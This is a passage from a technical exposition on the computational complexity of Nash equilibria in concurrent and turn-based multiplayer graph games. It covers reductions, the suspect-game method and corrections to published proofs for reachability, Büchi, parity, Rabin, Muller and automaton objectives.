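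A play amounts to a choice of truth values. If $A$ goes through $x_1$, $\neg x_2$ and $x_3$, then $C_1$ wins at $x_1$ and $C_2$ wins at $\neg x_2$. If she goes through $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, then $C_2$ loses, because these values make the second clause false. If she goes through $\neg x_1$, $\neg x_2$ and $x_3$, then $C_1$ loses. The other six of the eight plays satisfy the constraint.

For a formula with $p$ variables and $k$ clauses, the game has $3p+1$ states and $k+1$ players, so we can construct it in polynomial time. It has an equilibrium in which everyone wins if and only if the formula is satisfiable. The game is turn-based, so the reduction does not rely on simultaneous moves. Bose and colleagues use the same graph to prove PSPACE-hardness, but they divide the choices between Eve and Adam, so that Eve's choices stand for "there is a value" and Adam's for "for all values".

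For safety goals, we keep the graph and the sets, but each clause player now wants to avoid the literals in her clause. Player $A$ has nothing to avoid. The constraint becomes "$C_1$ and $C_2$ both lose". Both lose exactly when the play visits a literal from each clause, so the formula is again satisfiable if and only if a suitable equilibrium exists.

For co-Büchi goals, the play must be able to visit literals infinitely often, but if we simply return it from *end* to $q_1$, player $A$ can choose $x_1$ in one round and $\neg x_1$ in the next. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games*, Ummels (2008) prevents such inconsistent choices by adding a player for each variable, who can gain by leaving.

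In his game, player 0 repeatedly goes through the clauses in order and chooses one literal from each. Every occurrence of a literal in a clause has its own state. At a state for $\neg x_i$, player $i$ can let the play continue to the next clause or send it to a state $\bot$, where it stays. At a state for $x_i$, she has no choice. Player $i$ wins if the play visits states for $x_i$ only finitely often, and player 0 wins if it never reaches $\bot$. The constraint only requires player 0 to win.

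In the game for $\varphi$, suppose player 0 always picks $x_1$ from the first clause and $\neg x_1$ from the second. Player 1 loses, but at $\neg x_1$ she can go to $\bot$ and win, so this is not an equilibrium outcome. If player 0 always picks $x_1$ and $\neg x_2$ instead, player 1 still loses, but she never gets a choice. Player 2 wins because the play never visits $x_2$, and nobody gains by deviating.

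The general proof is similar. If the formula is satisfiable, player 0 can always pick literals that are true under a fixed satisfying assignment. If player $i$ loses, the variable $x_i$ is true, so the play never visits $\neg x_i$ and she cannot leave.

Conversely, take an equilibrium in which player 0 wins. If the play visits states for $x_i$ infinitely often, player $i$ loses, so the play can never visit a state for $\neg x_i$, because she would leave there. Let $x_i$ be true if the play visits its states infinitely often, and false otherwise. Player 0 picks some literal from each clause infinitely often, and that literal is true under this assignment.

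The constrained and plain existence problems are both NP-complete for reachability, safety and co-Büchi objectives. The plain problem is in NP because the algorithm for the constrained problem can leave out the bounds, and it is NP-hard because rounds of matching pennies can enforce the constraints. These results assume that the input lists all the transitions. If formulas describe the transitions instead, Bouyer and colleagues show that constrained existence becomes PSPACE-hard for reachability and safety objectives.

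The reductions also need a growing number of players. Ummels shows that constrained existence is solvable in polynomial time for turn-based games with co-Büchi objectives and a bounded number of players.

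## Why are Büchi goals easier?

When every player has a Büchi goal, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether an equilibrium exists, even with constraints on who wins. For reachability, safety and co-Büchi goals, the same question is NP-complete. Büchi goals are easier because visiting more states infinitely often never turns a winner into a loser. An algorithm can therefore look for the largest sets of recurring states instead of guessing a lasso. Ummels found such an algorithm for turn-based games, and Bouyer and colleagues extended the result to concurrent games in 2011.

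### One condition covers all the losers

Take the set $B_L$ from the algorithm for reachability goals, which contains the positions where some suspect $A$ in $L$ is at her target set $T_A$. With Büchi goals, Eve wins a play exactly when it visits $B_L$ only finitely often, which is a single co-Büchi condition. If the play visits $B_L$ infinitely often, then some position $(s,P)$ in $B_L$ occurs infinitely often. Since the set of suspects never grows, $P$ must be the final set, so the play visits the target of a remaining suspect in $L$ infinitely often, and Eve loses. Conversely, if a remaining suspect in $L$ wins, the play visits her target infinitely often after the set of suspects has settled, and each of these visits is in $B_L$.

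We can compute Eve's winning region with repeated attractors. Outside Adam's attractor of $B_L$, Eve can avoid $B_L$ forever, so she wins. She also wins wherever she can force the play into that part. We remove all these positions and repeat on the rest. When Adam's attractor covers everything that remains, he wins from there, because he can return to $B_L$ infinitely often. Each round before the last removes at least one position, so the computation takes polynomial time.

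### What the recurring states must satisfy

Let $K$ be the set of states that a play visits infinitely often. It determines the losers:

$$L(K)=\{A\mid K\cap T_A=\emptyset\}.$$

Let $W(L)$ be Eve's winning region when the losing set is $L$. An edge from $k$ to $k'$ is *secure against* $L$ if some move $m$ leads from $k$ to $k'$ and the position $(k,\mathrm{Agt},m)$ belongs to $W(L)$. This means Eve can propose this step without giving any player in $L$ a profitable deviation. Then $(k,\mathrm{Agt})$ belongs to $W(L)$ because Eve can propose $m$ there, and $(k',\mathrm{Agt})$ belongs to $W(L)$ because Adam can reach it by obeying.

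A non-empty set $K$ is the recurring set of an equilibrium that satisfies the constraints if and only if

1. the winners and losers that $K$ determines satisfy the constraints,
2. inside $K$, a path of edges secure against $L(K)$ leads from every state to every state, including back to itself, and
3. a path of edges secure against $L(K)$ leads from the start state to $K$.

If $K$ has these properties, the players can follow the path to $K$ and then stay in $K$, visiting all its states infinitely often. The play stays in Eve's winning region, and exactly the players in $L(K)$ lose. Since Büchi goals are prefix-independent, the play is an equilibrium outcome. Conversely, an equilibrium outcome uses only secure edges and keeps returning to each recurring state from all the others. Bouyer and colleagues list five conditions because they treat the states and edges of $K$ separately.

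### Splitting the graph

A graph has up to $2^n$ sets of states, so the algorithm cannot try every $K$. It uses strongly connected components instead. These are the maximal sets of states in which every state can reach every other, and an algorithm can find them in linear time. Starting with the graph of the whole game, the procedure is:

1. Split the current graph into strongly connected components, and discard any component without an edge.
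2. For each remaining component $C$, determine the losers $L(C)$ and compute $W(L(C))$.
3. Delete all edges of $C$ that are not secure against $L(C)$. If there are none, output $C$. Otherwise, return to step 1 with what is left of $C$.

The procedure deletes edges and also any state $k$ for which $(k,\mathrm{Agt})$ is outside Eve's winning region. No edge into or out of such a state is secure, so the state ends up isolated.

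A two-player game has three states, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and starts at $x$. At $x$, player A chooses whether to go to $y$ or $z$. From $y$ the play returns to $x$, and at $z$ it stays forever. A's target is $z$ and B's is $y$. The components are $\{x,y\}$ and $\{z\}$.

| Component | Loser | What Adam can do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x,y\}$ | A | if Eve proposes $y$ at $x$, go to $z$, with A as the only suspect | both edges deleted |
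| $\{z\}$ | B | nothing, since nobody has a choice at $z$ | output |

Eve cannot save $\{x,y\}$ by proposing $z$ at $x$, because Adam then obeys and A still wins. So $(x,\mathrm{Agt})$ is outside her winning region, and the edge from $y$ back to $x$ is not secure either. (Bouyer and colleagues remark that the trimmed set of edges is never empty, but here it is. This does no harm, as the procedure simply has nothing left to split.)

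The edge from $x$ to $z$ is secure against $\{B\}$. If Adam goes to $y$ instead, the only suspect is A, who wins in the candidate and has nothing to gain. So $\{z\}$ meets the third condition too, and the game has an equilibrium in which A wins and B loses.

### Why no equilibrium is lost

Suppose $K$ satisfies the second condition, and the current graph still contains $K$ with all its secure edges. These edges make $K$ strongly connected, so $K$ lies inside a single component $C$. We need to show that step 3 deletes none of these edges.

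Everyone who wins when $K$ recurs also wins when $C$ recurs, because $C$ contains all the states of $K$. Therefore

$$K\subseteq C\quad\Longrightarrow\quad L(C)\subseteq L(K)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad W(L(K))\subseteq W(L(C)).$$

The last step holds because a smaller losing set gives Eve fewer players to stop. So every edge secure against $L(K)$ is also secure against $L(C)$, and the procedure keeps it. Repeating the argument shows that some output set contains $K$.

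This output set is at least as good as $K$ for the other conditions, because everyone who wins in $K$ also wins in the larger set, and the secure path from the start state to $K$ is still secure and leads into the larger set. In the three-state game, the only output set is $\{z\}$, so A wins and B loses in every equilibrium, though the players may go back and forth between $x$ and $y$ for a while before ending in $z$.

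**Number of calls.** On a graph with $n$ states, the procedure examines at most $n^2$ components, and each examination solves one co-Büchi game of polynomial size. To prove the bound, we assign each examination to an edge. An examination either deletes an edge, and we assign it to a deleted edge, or outputs the component, and we assign it to any edge of that component. No edge is assigned twice, because deleted edges never return and different components share no edges. There are therefore at most as many examinations as edges, and the graph has at most $n^2$ edges.

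Turn-based games need less computation because there is only one suspect after a deviation. Ummels computes a winning region for each player once, at the start, and combines these regions for each component. His procedure only deletes states, and he bounds the number of calls by the number of states. He compares it to an algorithm by Emerson and Lei for one-player Streett games, which deletes the request states from any component that contains a request but no response. If a component has no target for $A$, Ummels's procedure deletes the states from which $A$ could force a win. In a concurrent game, separate regions for the players are not enough, because Eve may be able to stop either of two suspects but not both at once.

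### Adding constraints

If a player must lose, we delete her targets from the graph before the first split. We can't wait until the end, because a large output set in which she wins may contain a smaller set in which she loses. If a player must win, we run the procedure first and then keep only the output sets that contain one of her targets. This is enough because every valid $K$ in which she wins lies inside such a set. Ummels discards a component as soon as it appears if it lacks a required winner's target, since its subsets lack one too.

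Deleted targets may still appear on the path to $K$, because visiting them finitely often does not make a player win. The algorithm must therefore search the original graph for this path.

In the three-state game, requiring A to lose removes $z$. This leaves only $\{x,y\}$, which the procedure deletes as before, so the answer is "no". If B must win, the procedure outputs $\{z\}$, which does not contain $y$, so the answer is again "no".

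On the radio channel with two devices, all four states form one component. Without constraints, the procedure outputs this component at once because both players win in it. If both must lose, we delete *sent1* and *sent2*, which leaves *quiet* and *clash*. All edges between these two states are secure, because a player who deviates may get one message through, but Eve can then prevent any more by proposing that both send in every slot. The procedure outputs $\{\textit{quiet},\textit{clash}\}$, so there is an equilibrium in which both players lose.

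The output sets also reveal how many players can win together. Bhaduri shows that deciding whether some equilibrium has at least $v$ winners takes polynomial time for Büchi goals, but his proof needs a small repair. Consider this game, which starts at $q$:

| State | Who chooses | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | B | $p$ or $x$ |
| $p$ | nobody | $q$ |
| $x$ | A | $q$ or $z$ |
| $z$ | nobody | $z$ |

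A's target is $z$, B's is $x$, and players C and D both have the target $p$. In the component $\{p,q,x\}$ only A loses, but she could leave for $z$ from $x$. The procedure therefore deletes the edges between $q$ and $x$ and continues with $\{p,q\}$. B now loses as well, so the procedure must compute a new winning region. B can still go to $x$, but A can respond by going to $z$, where B loses. The procedure therefore keeps $\{p,q\}$, where C and D win.

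Bhaduri's algorithm only checks the winners of whole components of the original graph. For $v=2$, it checks whether B, C and D can be the winners, finds that they cannot, and returns "no". The correct answer is "yes", because of the equilibrium on $\{p,q\}$. We can fix this by running the splitting procedure without constraints and, among the output sets that satisfy the third condition, taking the one with the most winners.

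### Why the problem is P-complete

The algorithm places both the existence problem and the constrained existence problem in P, and Bouyer and colleagues show that both are also P-hard. P-hardness is defined using only translations that need logarithmic memory, because a polynomial-time translation could solve the problem itself. P-hard problems probably have no algorithm that becomes much faster when many processors share the work.

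The proof starts from the circuit-value problem, which is to decide whether a circuit of AND and OR gates with fixed inputs outputs true. We convert the circuit into a turn-based game with a state for every gate and input. The play starts at the output gate and moves backwards through the circuit. One player chooses the next state at OR gates, and the other chooses at AND gates. When the play reaches an input, it stays there. The OR player's targets are the true inputs, and the AND player's are the false ones.

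If the output is true, the OR player can keep the play on true gates, because a true OR gate has at least one true input to choose and all inputs of a true AND gate are true. If the output is false, the AND player can keep the play on false gates in the same way. So the circuit's output is true exactly when there is an equilibrium in which the AND player loses. This proves hardness for the constrained problem, even with two players who take turns.

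For the plain existence problem, we add a round of matching pennies. If the coins match, the play goes to a new state *off* and stays there. Otherwise, it enters the circuit. We make *off* the AND player's only target and leave the OR player's targets unchanged.

- If the circuit is true, there is no equilibrium. At *off*, the OR player gains by turning over her coin and then winning in the circuit. If the play enters the circuit, the AND player gains by turning over his.
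- If the circuit is false, the players can go to *off*. The AND player wins there, and he can threaten to keep the play on false gates if the OR player enters the circuit.

An equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the circuit is false.

### Why the method fails for co-Büchi goals

Eve's winning region takes polynomial time to compute for co-Büchi goals too, so the difficulty lies in the search for $K$. With these goals, visiting more states infinitely often can only add losers, so if $K\subseteq C$, then $L(K)\subseteq L(C)$, the reverse of what the proof needs. An edge that is not secure against $L(C)$ may be secure against $L(K)$, so deleting it can destroy a valid $K$.

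Ummels's game for the formula $(x_1\lor x_2)\land(\neg x_1\lor\neg x_2)$ shows this. Player $i$ wants to visit $x_i$ only finitely often and can leave for $\bot$ at $\neg x_i$. Suppose we require player 0, who picks the literals and loses at $\bot$, to win. Without $\bot$, the clauses and literals form one component, in which players 1 and 2 both lose. Either of them could win by leaving, so the procedure deletes $\neg x_1$ and $\neg x_2$. The second clause then has no literals left, and the whole component is removed.

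But there is an equilibrium in which player 0 always chooses $x_1$ and $\neg x_2$, since the only loser, player 1, never gets a chance to leave. In another, player 0 always chooses $x_2$ and $\neg x_1$. If both pairs of literals recur, players 1 and 2 both lose and can both leave, so the union of the two valid sets is not valid. For Büchi goals, the union of two overlapping valid sets always satisfies the second condition, which is why a few large sets can represent all the valid sets. With $m$ such pairs of clauses, each with its own two variables, there are at least $2^m$ valid sets, and no two of these have a valid union.

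Co-Büchi goals are also easy if we know which players lose. We delete the winners' targets and every edge that is not secure against $L$, then look for a component that contains a target of each loser and satisfies the third condition. If the constraints leave the results of $b$ players open, we only need to do this for $2^b$ losing sets. For turn-based games, Ummels combines both methods into a polynomial-time algorithm that allows any number of players with Büchi goals and a bounded number with co-Büchi goals.

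## What do parity, Rabin, Muller and automaton goals cost?

For reachability, safety and co-Büchi goals, an algorithm can guess a lasso and check in polynomial time that Eve can answer every deviation from it. With parity and Rabin goals, this check is coNP-hard even with two suspects remaining. Both existence problems are complete for $\mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}_{\parallel}$, so they are outside NP unless NP equals coNP. Muller goals raise the complexity to PSPACE. Goals given by automata are at least as hard, because combining the automata with the game can make the game exponentially larger.

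### How a Rabin player loses

Suppose player $A$ has a Rabin objective with pairs $(Q_{i,A},R_{i,A})$. She loses exactly when, for every $i$, the play visits $Q_{i,A}$ only finitely often or $R_{i,A}$ infinitely often, which is the Streett condition with the same pairs.

In the suspect game, Eve has to satisfy these pairs for each player $A$ in $L$, but only if $A$ remains a suspect for ever. We can build this exception into the pairs:

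$$Q'_{i,A}=\{(s,P)\mid s\in Q_{i,A}\text{ and }A\in P\},\qquad R'_{i,A}=\{(s,P)\mid s\in R_{i,A}\text{ or }A\notin P\}.$$

As long as $A$ is a suspect, the new pairs behave like the old ones. Once she is no longer a suspect, the play never visits $Q'_{i,A}$ again, so all her pairs hold automatically. Eve's goal is therefore a single Streett condition containing the pairs of all the players in $L$.

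Bouyer and colleagues put the positions with $A\notin P$ into $Q'_{i,A}$ instead of $R'_{i,A}$. With their definition, Eve would lose whenever a player in $L$ drops out of $P$, even if Adam has picked a state that no single player could have caused. This must be a slip, since their proof relies on the opposite, and moving these positions to $R'_{i,A}$ fixes it.

Parity goals are a special case of Rabin goals, with one pair for each even priority. If $p(s)$ is the priority of $s$ and the smallest recurring priority decides, the pairs are

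$$Q_i=\{s\mid p(s)=2i\},\qquad R_i=\{s\mid p(s)\text{ is odd and }p(s)<2i\}.$$

If the smallest recurring priority is $2i$, the play satisfies pair $i$. Conversely, if the play satisfies pair $i$, then $2i$ recurs and no smaller odd priority does, so the smallest recurring priority is even.

In the earlier parity example on the radio channel, *clash* has priority 1, *sent1* has 2 and the other states have 3. The only pair that matters is $Q_1=\{\textit{sent1}\}$ and $R_1=\{\textit{clash}\}$, which requires player 1 to keep getting through and clashes to stop. The 2015 article instead puts the states with odd priorities above $2i$ into $R_i$. This would be right if the largest recurring priority decided, but the article uses the smallest. On the channel, its translation would require *quiet* and *sent2* to stop and would allow clashes to continue.

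### Why two suspects are harder than one

If only one suspect $A$ is left and she has a parity goal, Eve plays an ordinary parity game, because adding 1 to every priority turns $A$'s losses into wins for Eve. Eve's winning positions then have short proofs, so the constrained existence problem is in NP for turn-based games.

With two suspects, the same game can encode the question whether a formula is unsatisfiable. Take a formula $\varphi$ whose clauses have three literals each. Player A repeatedly chooses a clause. Players B and C then each choose a number from 0 to 2, and the sum modulo 3 determines which literal of the clause the play visits. The literals have these priorities:

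| State | Priority for B | Priority for C |
|---|---|---|
| $x_j$ | $2j$ | $2j-1$ |
| $\neg x_j$ | $2j-1$ | $2j$ |

All other states have a large odd priority for both. Suppose B and C are the suspects and both are in $L$. Whatever numbers Eve proposes, B and C could each have led the play to any of the three literals by changing only her own number. Both therefore remain suspects whichever literal Adam picks, so in effect Eve picks the clauses and Adam picks the literals.

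If $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, Eve wins. She remembers which literal of each variable the play visited last and treats that literal as true. Some clause is false under these values, and she picks it. Adam then has to visit a literal that was false, which changes the value of its variable. If a variable recurs, its value changes infinitely often, so both its literals recur. For the recurring variable with the smallest index $j$, the smallest recurring priority is therefore $2j-1$ for both B and C, so both lose.

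If $\varphi$ is satisfiable, Adam wins by always visiting a literal that is true under a fixed satisfying assignment. Then only one literal of the variable $x_j$ recurs. If it is $x_j$, B wins, and if it is $\neg x_j$, C wins.

So Eve wins exactly when $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, and finding out whether she wins is coNP-hard. (Bouyer and colleagues use the priorities $2j$ and $2j+1$, which again fit the convention with the largest priority. With the smallest, B and C would both win when both literals recur.)

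### One batch of questions

To find an equilibrium, an algorithm has to guess a lasso and then show that Eve wins after every deviation. Short proofs exist only for the positions where she loses. From those positions, Adam has a winning strategy that depends only on the current position. Once we fix that strategy, only Eve has choices left, and we can use the method of Emerson and Lei to check in polynomial time that none of her plays satisfies the Streett condition.

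Bouyer and colleagues avoid this by counting Eve's winning positions. A *case* is a triple $(t,P,K)$, where $(t,P)$ is a position that Adam can reach by disobeying and $K$ is a subset of $P$. Eve wins the case if she can win from $(t,P)$ when $K$ is the losing set. If $L$ is the losing set of the lasso, a deviation to $(t,P)$ leads to the case $(t,P,P\cap L)$. There are at most $|\mathrm{States}|\cdot|\mathrm{Tab}|^2$ cases, because $2^{|P|}$ is at most the number of table entries at the state where Adam first disobeyed.

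The algorithm submits two groups of NP questions together:

- For every case: does Adam win it?
- For every number $m$ from 0 to the number of cases: is there a set $W$ of exactly $m$ cases, a winning strategy for Adam in every case outside $W$, and a lasso that satisfies the constraints and whose deviations all lead to cases in $W$?

The algorithm uses the answers to the first group to compute the number $M$ of cases that Eve wins. It then looks up the second group's answer for $m=M$ and ignores the others.

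That answer is correct because Adam's strategies prove that Eve loses every case outside $W$. So $W$ contains all $M$ cases that she wins, and since it has only $M$ elements, it contains no others. Suppose Eve wins six of ten cases. For $m=6$, the answer is "yes" only if $W$ consists of exactly those six cases. For $m=5$, it is always "no", since at least one of her six cases would be outside $W$. For $m=7$, it may be a false "yes", because $W$ can include a case that she loses.

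We ask about all values of $m$ in advance so that one round is enough. If we waited for the answers to the first group and then asked a single question about the lasso, we would need two rounds.

### Counting satisfiable formulas

The matching lower bound is a reduction from the problem of deciding whether an even number of formulas in a list are satisfiable, which is complete for $\mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}_{\parallel}$. In the resulting game, player A goes through the formulas in order and claims for each either that it is satisfiable or that it is not. The states record whether she has made an even or odd number of "satisfiable" claims so far. At the last formula she can only make the claim that leaves this number even, and the play then returns to the start. She wins if the play returns to the start infinitely often.

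Other players punish false claims:

- After "satisfiable", A has to pick one literal from every clause, as in Ummels's game for co-Büchi goals. If the formula is unsatisfiable and A keeps making this claim, both literals of some variable recur, and that variable's player gains by leaving at the negative one.
- After "unsatisfiable", B and C each pick 0 or 1. If they pick the same number, A continues with the next formula. If not, the play enters the clause-and-literal game for the current formula and stays there. When the formula is satisfiable, B or C gains by entering it.

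We now ask for an equilibrium in which A wins and B and C lose. Such an equilibrium exists for the list $x$, $x\land\neg x$, $\neg x$. In every lap, A says "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable", "satisfiable", and all three claims are true. If we remove the last formula, only one of the remaining formulas is satisfiable. Every lap still contains an even number of "satisfiable" claims, so at least one claim per lap is false. Since there are only two formulas, some false claim recurs infinitely often, and some player gains by deviating.

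This proves hardness for the constrained problem. For the plain existence problem, rounds of matching pennies can force a player to win, but not to lose. Bouyer and colleagues therefore add an opponent for B and one for C, each with that player's priorities increased by 1. B's opponent wins exactly when B loses, and likewise for C, so it is enough to force A and the two opponents to win.

### Streett, Muller and circuit goals

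If the players have Streett goals, Eve has to make every remaining suspect in $L$ violate one of that suspect's Streett pairs, which amounts to satisfying several Rabin conditions at once. With one suspect, this is a two-player Rabin game, so deciding whether Eve wins is NP-complete. With two suspects it is also coNP-hard, because every parity goal is also a Streett goal. Since the problem is NP-hard, Adam's winning positions have no short proofs unless NP equals coNP, and the counting method no longer works. Bouyer and colleagues show that the existence problems for Streett goals are $\mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}_{\parallel}$-hard and in PSPACE, but these bounds do not match.

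The PSPACE bound comes from circuit goals, which can express all the conditions on recurring states. For a Streett pair, the circuit checks that no state in $Q_i$ recurs or that some state in $R_i$ does. For a Muller goal, it checks whether the colours that recur are exactly those in one of the listed sets.

Let $C_A$ be the circuit of player $A$, and let the input $x_{s,P}$ be true if the position $(s,P)$ recurs in the suspect game. Eve wins exactly when the following circuit outputs true:

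$$F_L=\neg\bigvee_{P}\ \bigvee_{A\in P\cap L}\Big(\bigvee_{s}x_{s,P}\ \land\ C_A\big((x_{s,P})_{s}\big)\Big).$$

Only positions with the final set of suspects can recur. The first part inside the brackets picks out this set, and the second tests whether $A$ wins. Without the first part, a circuit that outputs true when all its inputs are false would make Eve lose because of sets that do not recur. The suspect game has only polynomially many reachable sets $P$, so $F_L$ has polynomial size.

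The algorithm guesses a short lasso and solves the two-player game with the condition $F_L$ in polynomial memory. A deterministic algorithm can try every guess in turn, reusing the same memory, so the problem stays in PSPACE. Solving two-player games with circuit or Muller goals is already PSPACE-hard, and adding an initial round of matching pennies reduces this problem to the existence problem. Both existence problems are therefore PSPACE-complete for circuit and Muller goals.

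For Muller goals, the hardness depends on colours, which can make the input much shorter. If 20 states share 10 colours, with two states per colour, a single entry listing all 10 colours represents $3^{10}=59{,}049$ sets of states, because either or both states of each colour may recur.

### Adding an automaton to the game

Suppose player $A$'s goal is a deterministic Rabin automaton with transition function $\delta$. (Goals in temporal logic can also be translated into automata, at a further cost.) In the product with the game, a move $m$ leads from the pair $(s,q)$ to

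$$\mathrm{Tab}'((s,q),m)=(\mathrm{Tab}(s,m),\,\delta(q,s)).$$

The automaton reads the current state $s$, so its next state does not depend on the move. Player $A$'s goal becomes a Rabin condition on the automaton's part of the pairs. We repeat this for every player.

The product must not change the set of equilibria. As the example with *forkA* and *forkB* showed, it is not enough that the two games can match each other step by step, because an equilibrium also depends on what the states reveal about the deviator. Bouyer and colleagues therefore use a stronger notion, game simulation. It relates states of a game $\mathcal{G}$ to states of a game $\mathcal{G}'$ with the same players. Whenever $s$ is related to $s'$, every move $m$ at $s$ needs a corresponding move $m'$ at $s'$ such that

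1. the states to which $m$ and $m'$ lead are related, and
2. for every state $t'$ of $\mathcal{G}'$ there is a related state $t$ of $\mathcal{G}$ with $\mathrm{Susp}((s',t'),m')\subseteq\mathrm{Susp}((s,t),m)$.

The second condition ensures that whoever can cause a deviation in $\mathcal{G}'$ can also cause a matching one in $\mathcal{G}$. If every player compares related plays in the same way, an equilibrium of $\mathcal{G}$ gives an equilibrium of $\mathcal{G}'$. The players in $\mathcal{G}'$ keep track of a matching history in $\mathcal{G}$ and use the moves that correspond to the equilibrium of $\mathcal{G}$. If $B$ gained by deviating in $\mathcal{G}'$, she would be a suspect at every step of the new play, and therefore at every step of the matching play in $\mathcal{G}$. She could then have produced the matching play alone and gained in $\mathcal{G}$.

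In the fork example, let $\mathcal{G}$ be the game with the single state *fork* and $\mathcal{G}'$ the game with *forkA* and *forkB*. After the proposed move (0,0) at *meet*, A is the only suspect at *forkA* and B is the only suspect at *forkB*. Both are suspects at *fork*, so the second condition holds, and any equilibrium of $\mathcal{G}$ would carry over to $\mathcal{G}'$. The condition fails in the other direction because the suspect set $\{A, B\}$ at *fork* is contained in neither $\{A\}$ nor $\{B\}$. This is why $\mathcal{G}'$ can have an equilibrium that $\mathcal{G}$ lacks.

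The product and the original game simulate each other. From $(s,q)$, all moves lead to the same automaton state, so the suspects are the same in both games. The product therefore preserves equilibria in both directions. This notion of simulation comes from the group's 2010 work on timed games, where it justifies reducing a timed game to a finite one.

### Between PSPACE and EXPTIME

The product can be exponentially larger than the game, but the number of Rabin pairs does not grow. A known algorithm solves Streett games with $N$ positions and $k$ pairs in time $O(N^k\cdot k!)$. If $N$ is exponential in the input length and $k$ is at most that length, the running time is still only exponential.

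The algorithm of Bouyer and colleagues tries all $2^n$ losing sets for $n$ players and solves the suspect game for each. It then searches Eve's winning region for a lasso with the right winners. For each winner, it tries every pair that the winner might satisfy. For each pair of a loser, it tries both ways of failing the pair, which are avoiding $Q_i$ from some point on and visiting $R_i$ infinitely often. The search for each combination takes time polynomial in the size of the product, so both existence problems are in EXPTIME. An earlier algorithm by Fisman and colleagues takes doubly exponential time.

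The lower bound comes from a reduction from the PSPACE-complete problem of deciding whether several finite automata all accept some common finite word. The game's states are the letters, a start state and a state *final*. One player makes all the choices and wins every play. She spells out a word and can end it by moving to *final* and staying there forever. Each of the given automata has its own player, whose goal is a Büchi automaton that accepts the plays that spell a word in that automaton's language and then stay at *final*. An equilibrium in which everyone wins exists exactly when the languages have a word in common.

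Such a word can be very long. Four small automata can check that a word's length is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7 respectively, but the shortest non-empty word that all four accept has 210 letters. These goals depend on more than which states occur and which recur, so a lasso whose length is at most quadratic in the number of game states is no longer enough.

In the abstract of their 2011 conference paper, Bouyer and colleagues announced that the existence problem is EXPTIME-complete for deterministic Büchi automata and PSPACE-complete for 1-weak automata, whose only cycles are loops from a state to itself. In the journal version, they list the problem for Büchi automata only as PSPACE-hard and in EXPTIME. They do not explain the change in their section on automaton goals.

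There is a good reason to doubt the stronger claim, at least when the input lists all transitions. After a deviation, Eve's condition depends only on the automata of the remaining suspects, so we can ignore the others. If $P$ is the set of suspects and each automaton has at most $q$ states, where $q\geq 2$, the number of combined automaton states is at most

$$q^{|P|}\le q^{\log_2|\mathrm{Tab}|}=|\mathrm{Tab}|^{\log_2 q}.$$

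This is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. An algorithm can guess the lasso one step at a time, storing only the current state of the game and of each automaton, and check each deviation by solving a game of roughly this size. It therefore needs memory at most $|\mathrm{Tab}|^{O(\log q)}$, up to factors polynomial in the input. If the problem were EXPTIME-hard, every problem in EXPTIME could be solved within a similar memory bound, which would be very surprising.

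In turn-based games only one suspect remains, so polynomial memory is enough. The word-spelling game is also turn-based, so the constrained problem is PSPACE-complete for turn-based games. The exact complexity for concurrent games in general still seems to be unknown.

*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) proves an EXPTIME-completeness result for goals given by parity automata, but for strong secure equilibria rather than Nash equilibria. In a strong secure equilibrium, no coalition can harm another player without also harming one of its own members. The argument about small sets of suspects does not apply because whole coalitions may deviate.

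### All the objectives together

The table gives the computational complexity for concurrent games with pure strategies and explicit transition tables. The third column applies to both the plain and the constrained existence problem.

| Objective | Value problem | Existence of an equilibrium | Eve's goal against the losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | P-complete | NP-complete | one safety condition |
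| Safety | P-complete | NP-complete | several reachability conditions |
| Büchi | P-complete | P-complete | one co-Büchi condition |
| Co-Büchi | P-complete | NP-complete | several Büchi conditions |
| Parity | in NP and coNP | $\mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}_{\parallel}$-complete | several parity conditions |
| Rabin | NP-complete | $\mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}_{\parallel}$-complete | one Streett condition |
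| Streett | coNP-complete | $\mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}_{\parallel}$-hard, in PSPACE | several Rabin conditions |
| Muller | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | one circuit condition |
| Circuit | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | one circuit condition |
| Deterministic Büchi automaton | P-complete | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME | co-Büchi condition on the product |
| Deterministic Rabin automaton | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME | Streett condition on the product |

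The value problem is cheap for automaton goals because it needs only one player's automaton.

For parity goals, the value problem amounts to solving a two-player parity game. Jurdziński showed in 1998 that this problem is in UP and coUP, the versions of NP and coNP in which every proof is unique. In 2017 Calude, Jain and colleagues found an algorithm that takes quasi-polynomial time, roughly $n^{\log d}$ for $n$ positions and $d$ priorities. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm or shown that none exists.

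A polynomial-time algorithm for parity games would not make the equilibrium problem easy. It would speed up the check after a deviation when there is only one suspect, as in turn-based games or when the players see each other's actions. But the hardness proof above would still hold, because it uses two suspects whom Eve must defeat together.

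## How hard is it to ask who must win?

As on the radio channel, a turn-based game can have one equilibrium in which everyone wins and another in which everyone loses, so knowing that an equilibrium exists may not help much. In a two-player example, player 1 can go from $a$ to $b$ or $n$, and player 2 can go from $b$ to $w$ or $n$. The play then stays at $w$, where both win, or at $n$, where both lose. Going to $w$ through $b$ is an equilibrium outcome. Going straight to $n$ is another if player 2 plans to go from $b$ to $n$, because player 1 then gains nothing by going to $b$.

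The existence proof for turn-based games can produce either outcome, because player 1 cannot force a win from $a$ and so may choose arbitrarily. Ummels similarly criticises the algorithm by Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdzinski because it may return an equilibrium where all players lose even if there are others where all win. He therefore adds constraints to the problem.

Constraints make little difference to the algorithms described so far. These algorithms already have to settle who loses before they can check any deviation, so comparing the losers with the constraints adds only one easy test. Showing that the problems are also equally hard requires reductions from one to another, and Bouyer and colleagues use three.

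### From forcing a win to finding an equilibrium

The first reduction turns the value problem into a constrained existence problem. It starts with a determined two-player game in which A has some objective and B tries to stop her, and changes B's objective so that B wins every play. A cannot force a win in the original game if and only if the new game has an equilibrium in which A loses.

- Suppose there is such an equilibrium. A cannot win by changing her strategy, so B's strategy defeats all of A's strategies. Hence A cannot force a win.
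- Suppose A cannot force a win. By determinacy, B has a strategy that always makes her lose. Together with any strategy of A, it forms an equilibrium, because A cannot gain and B has already won.

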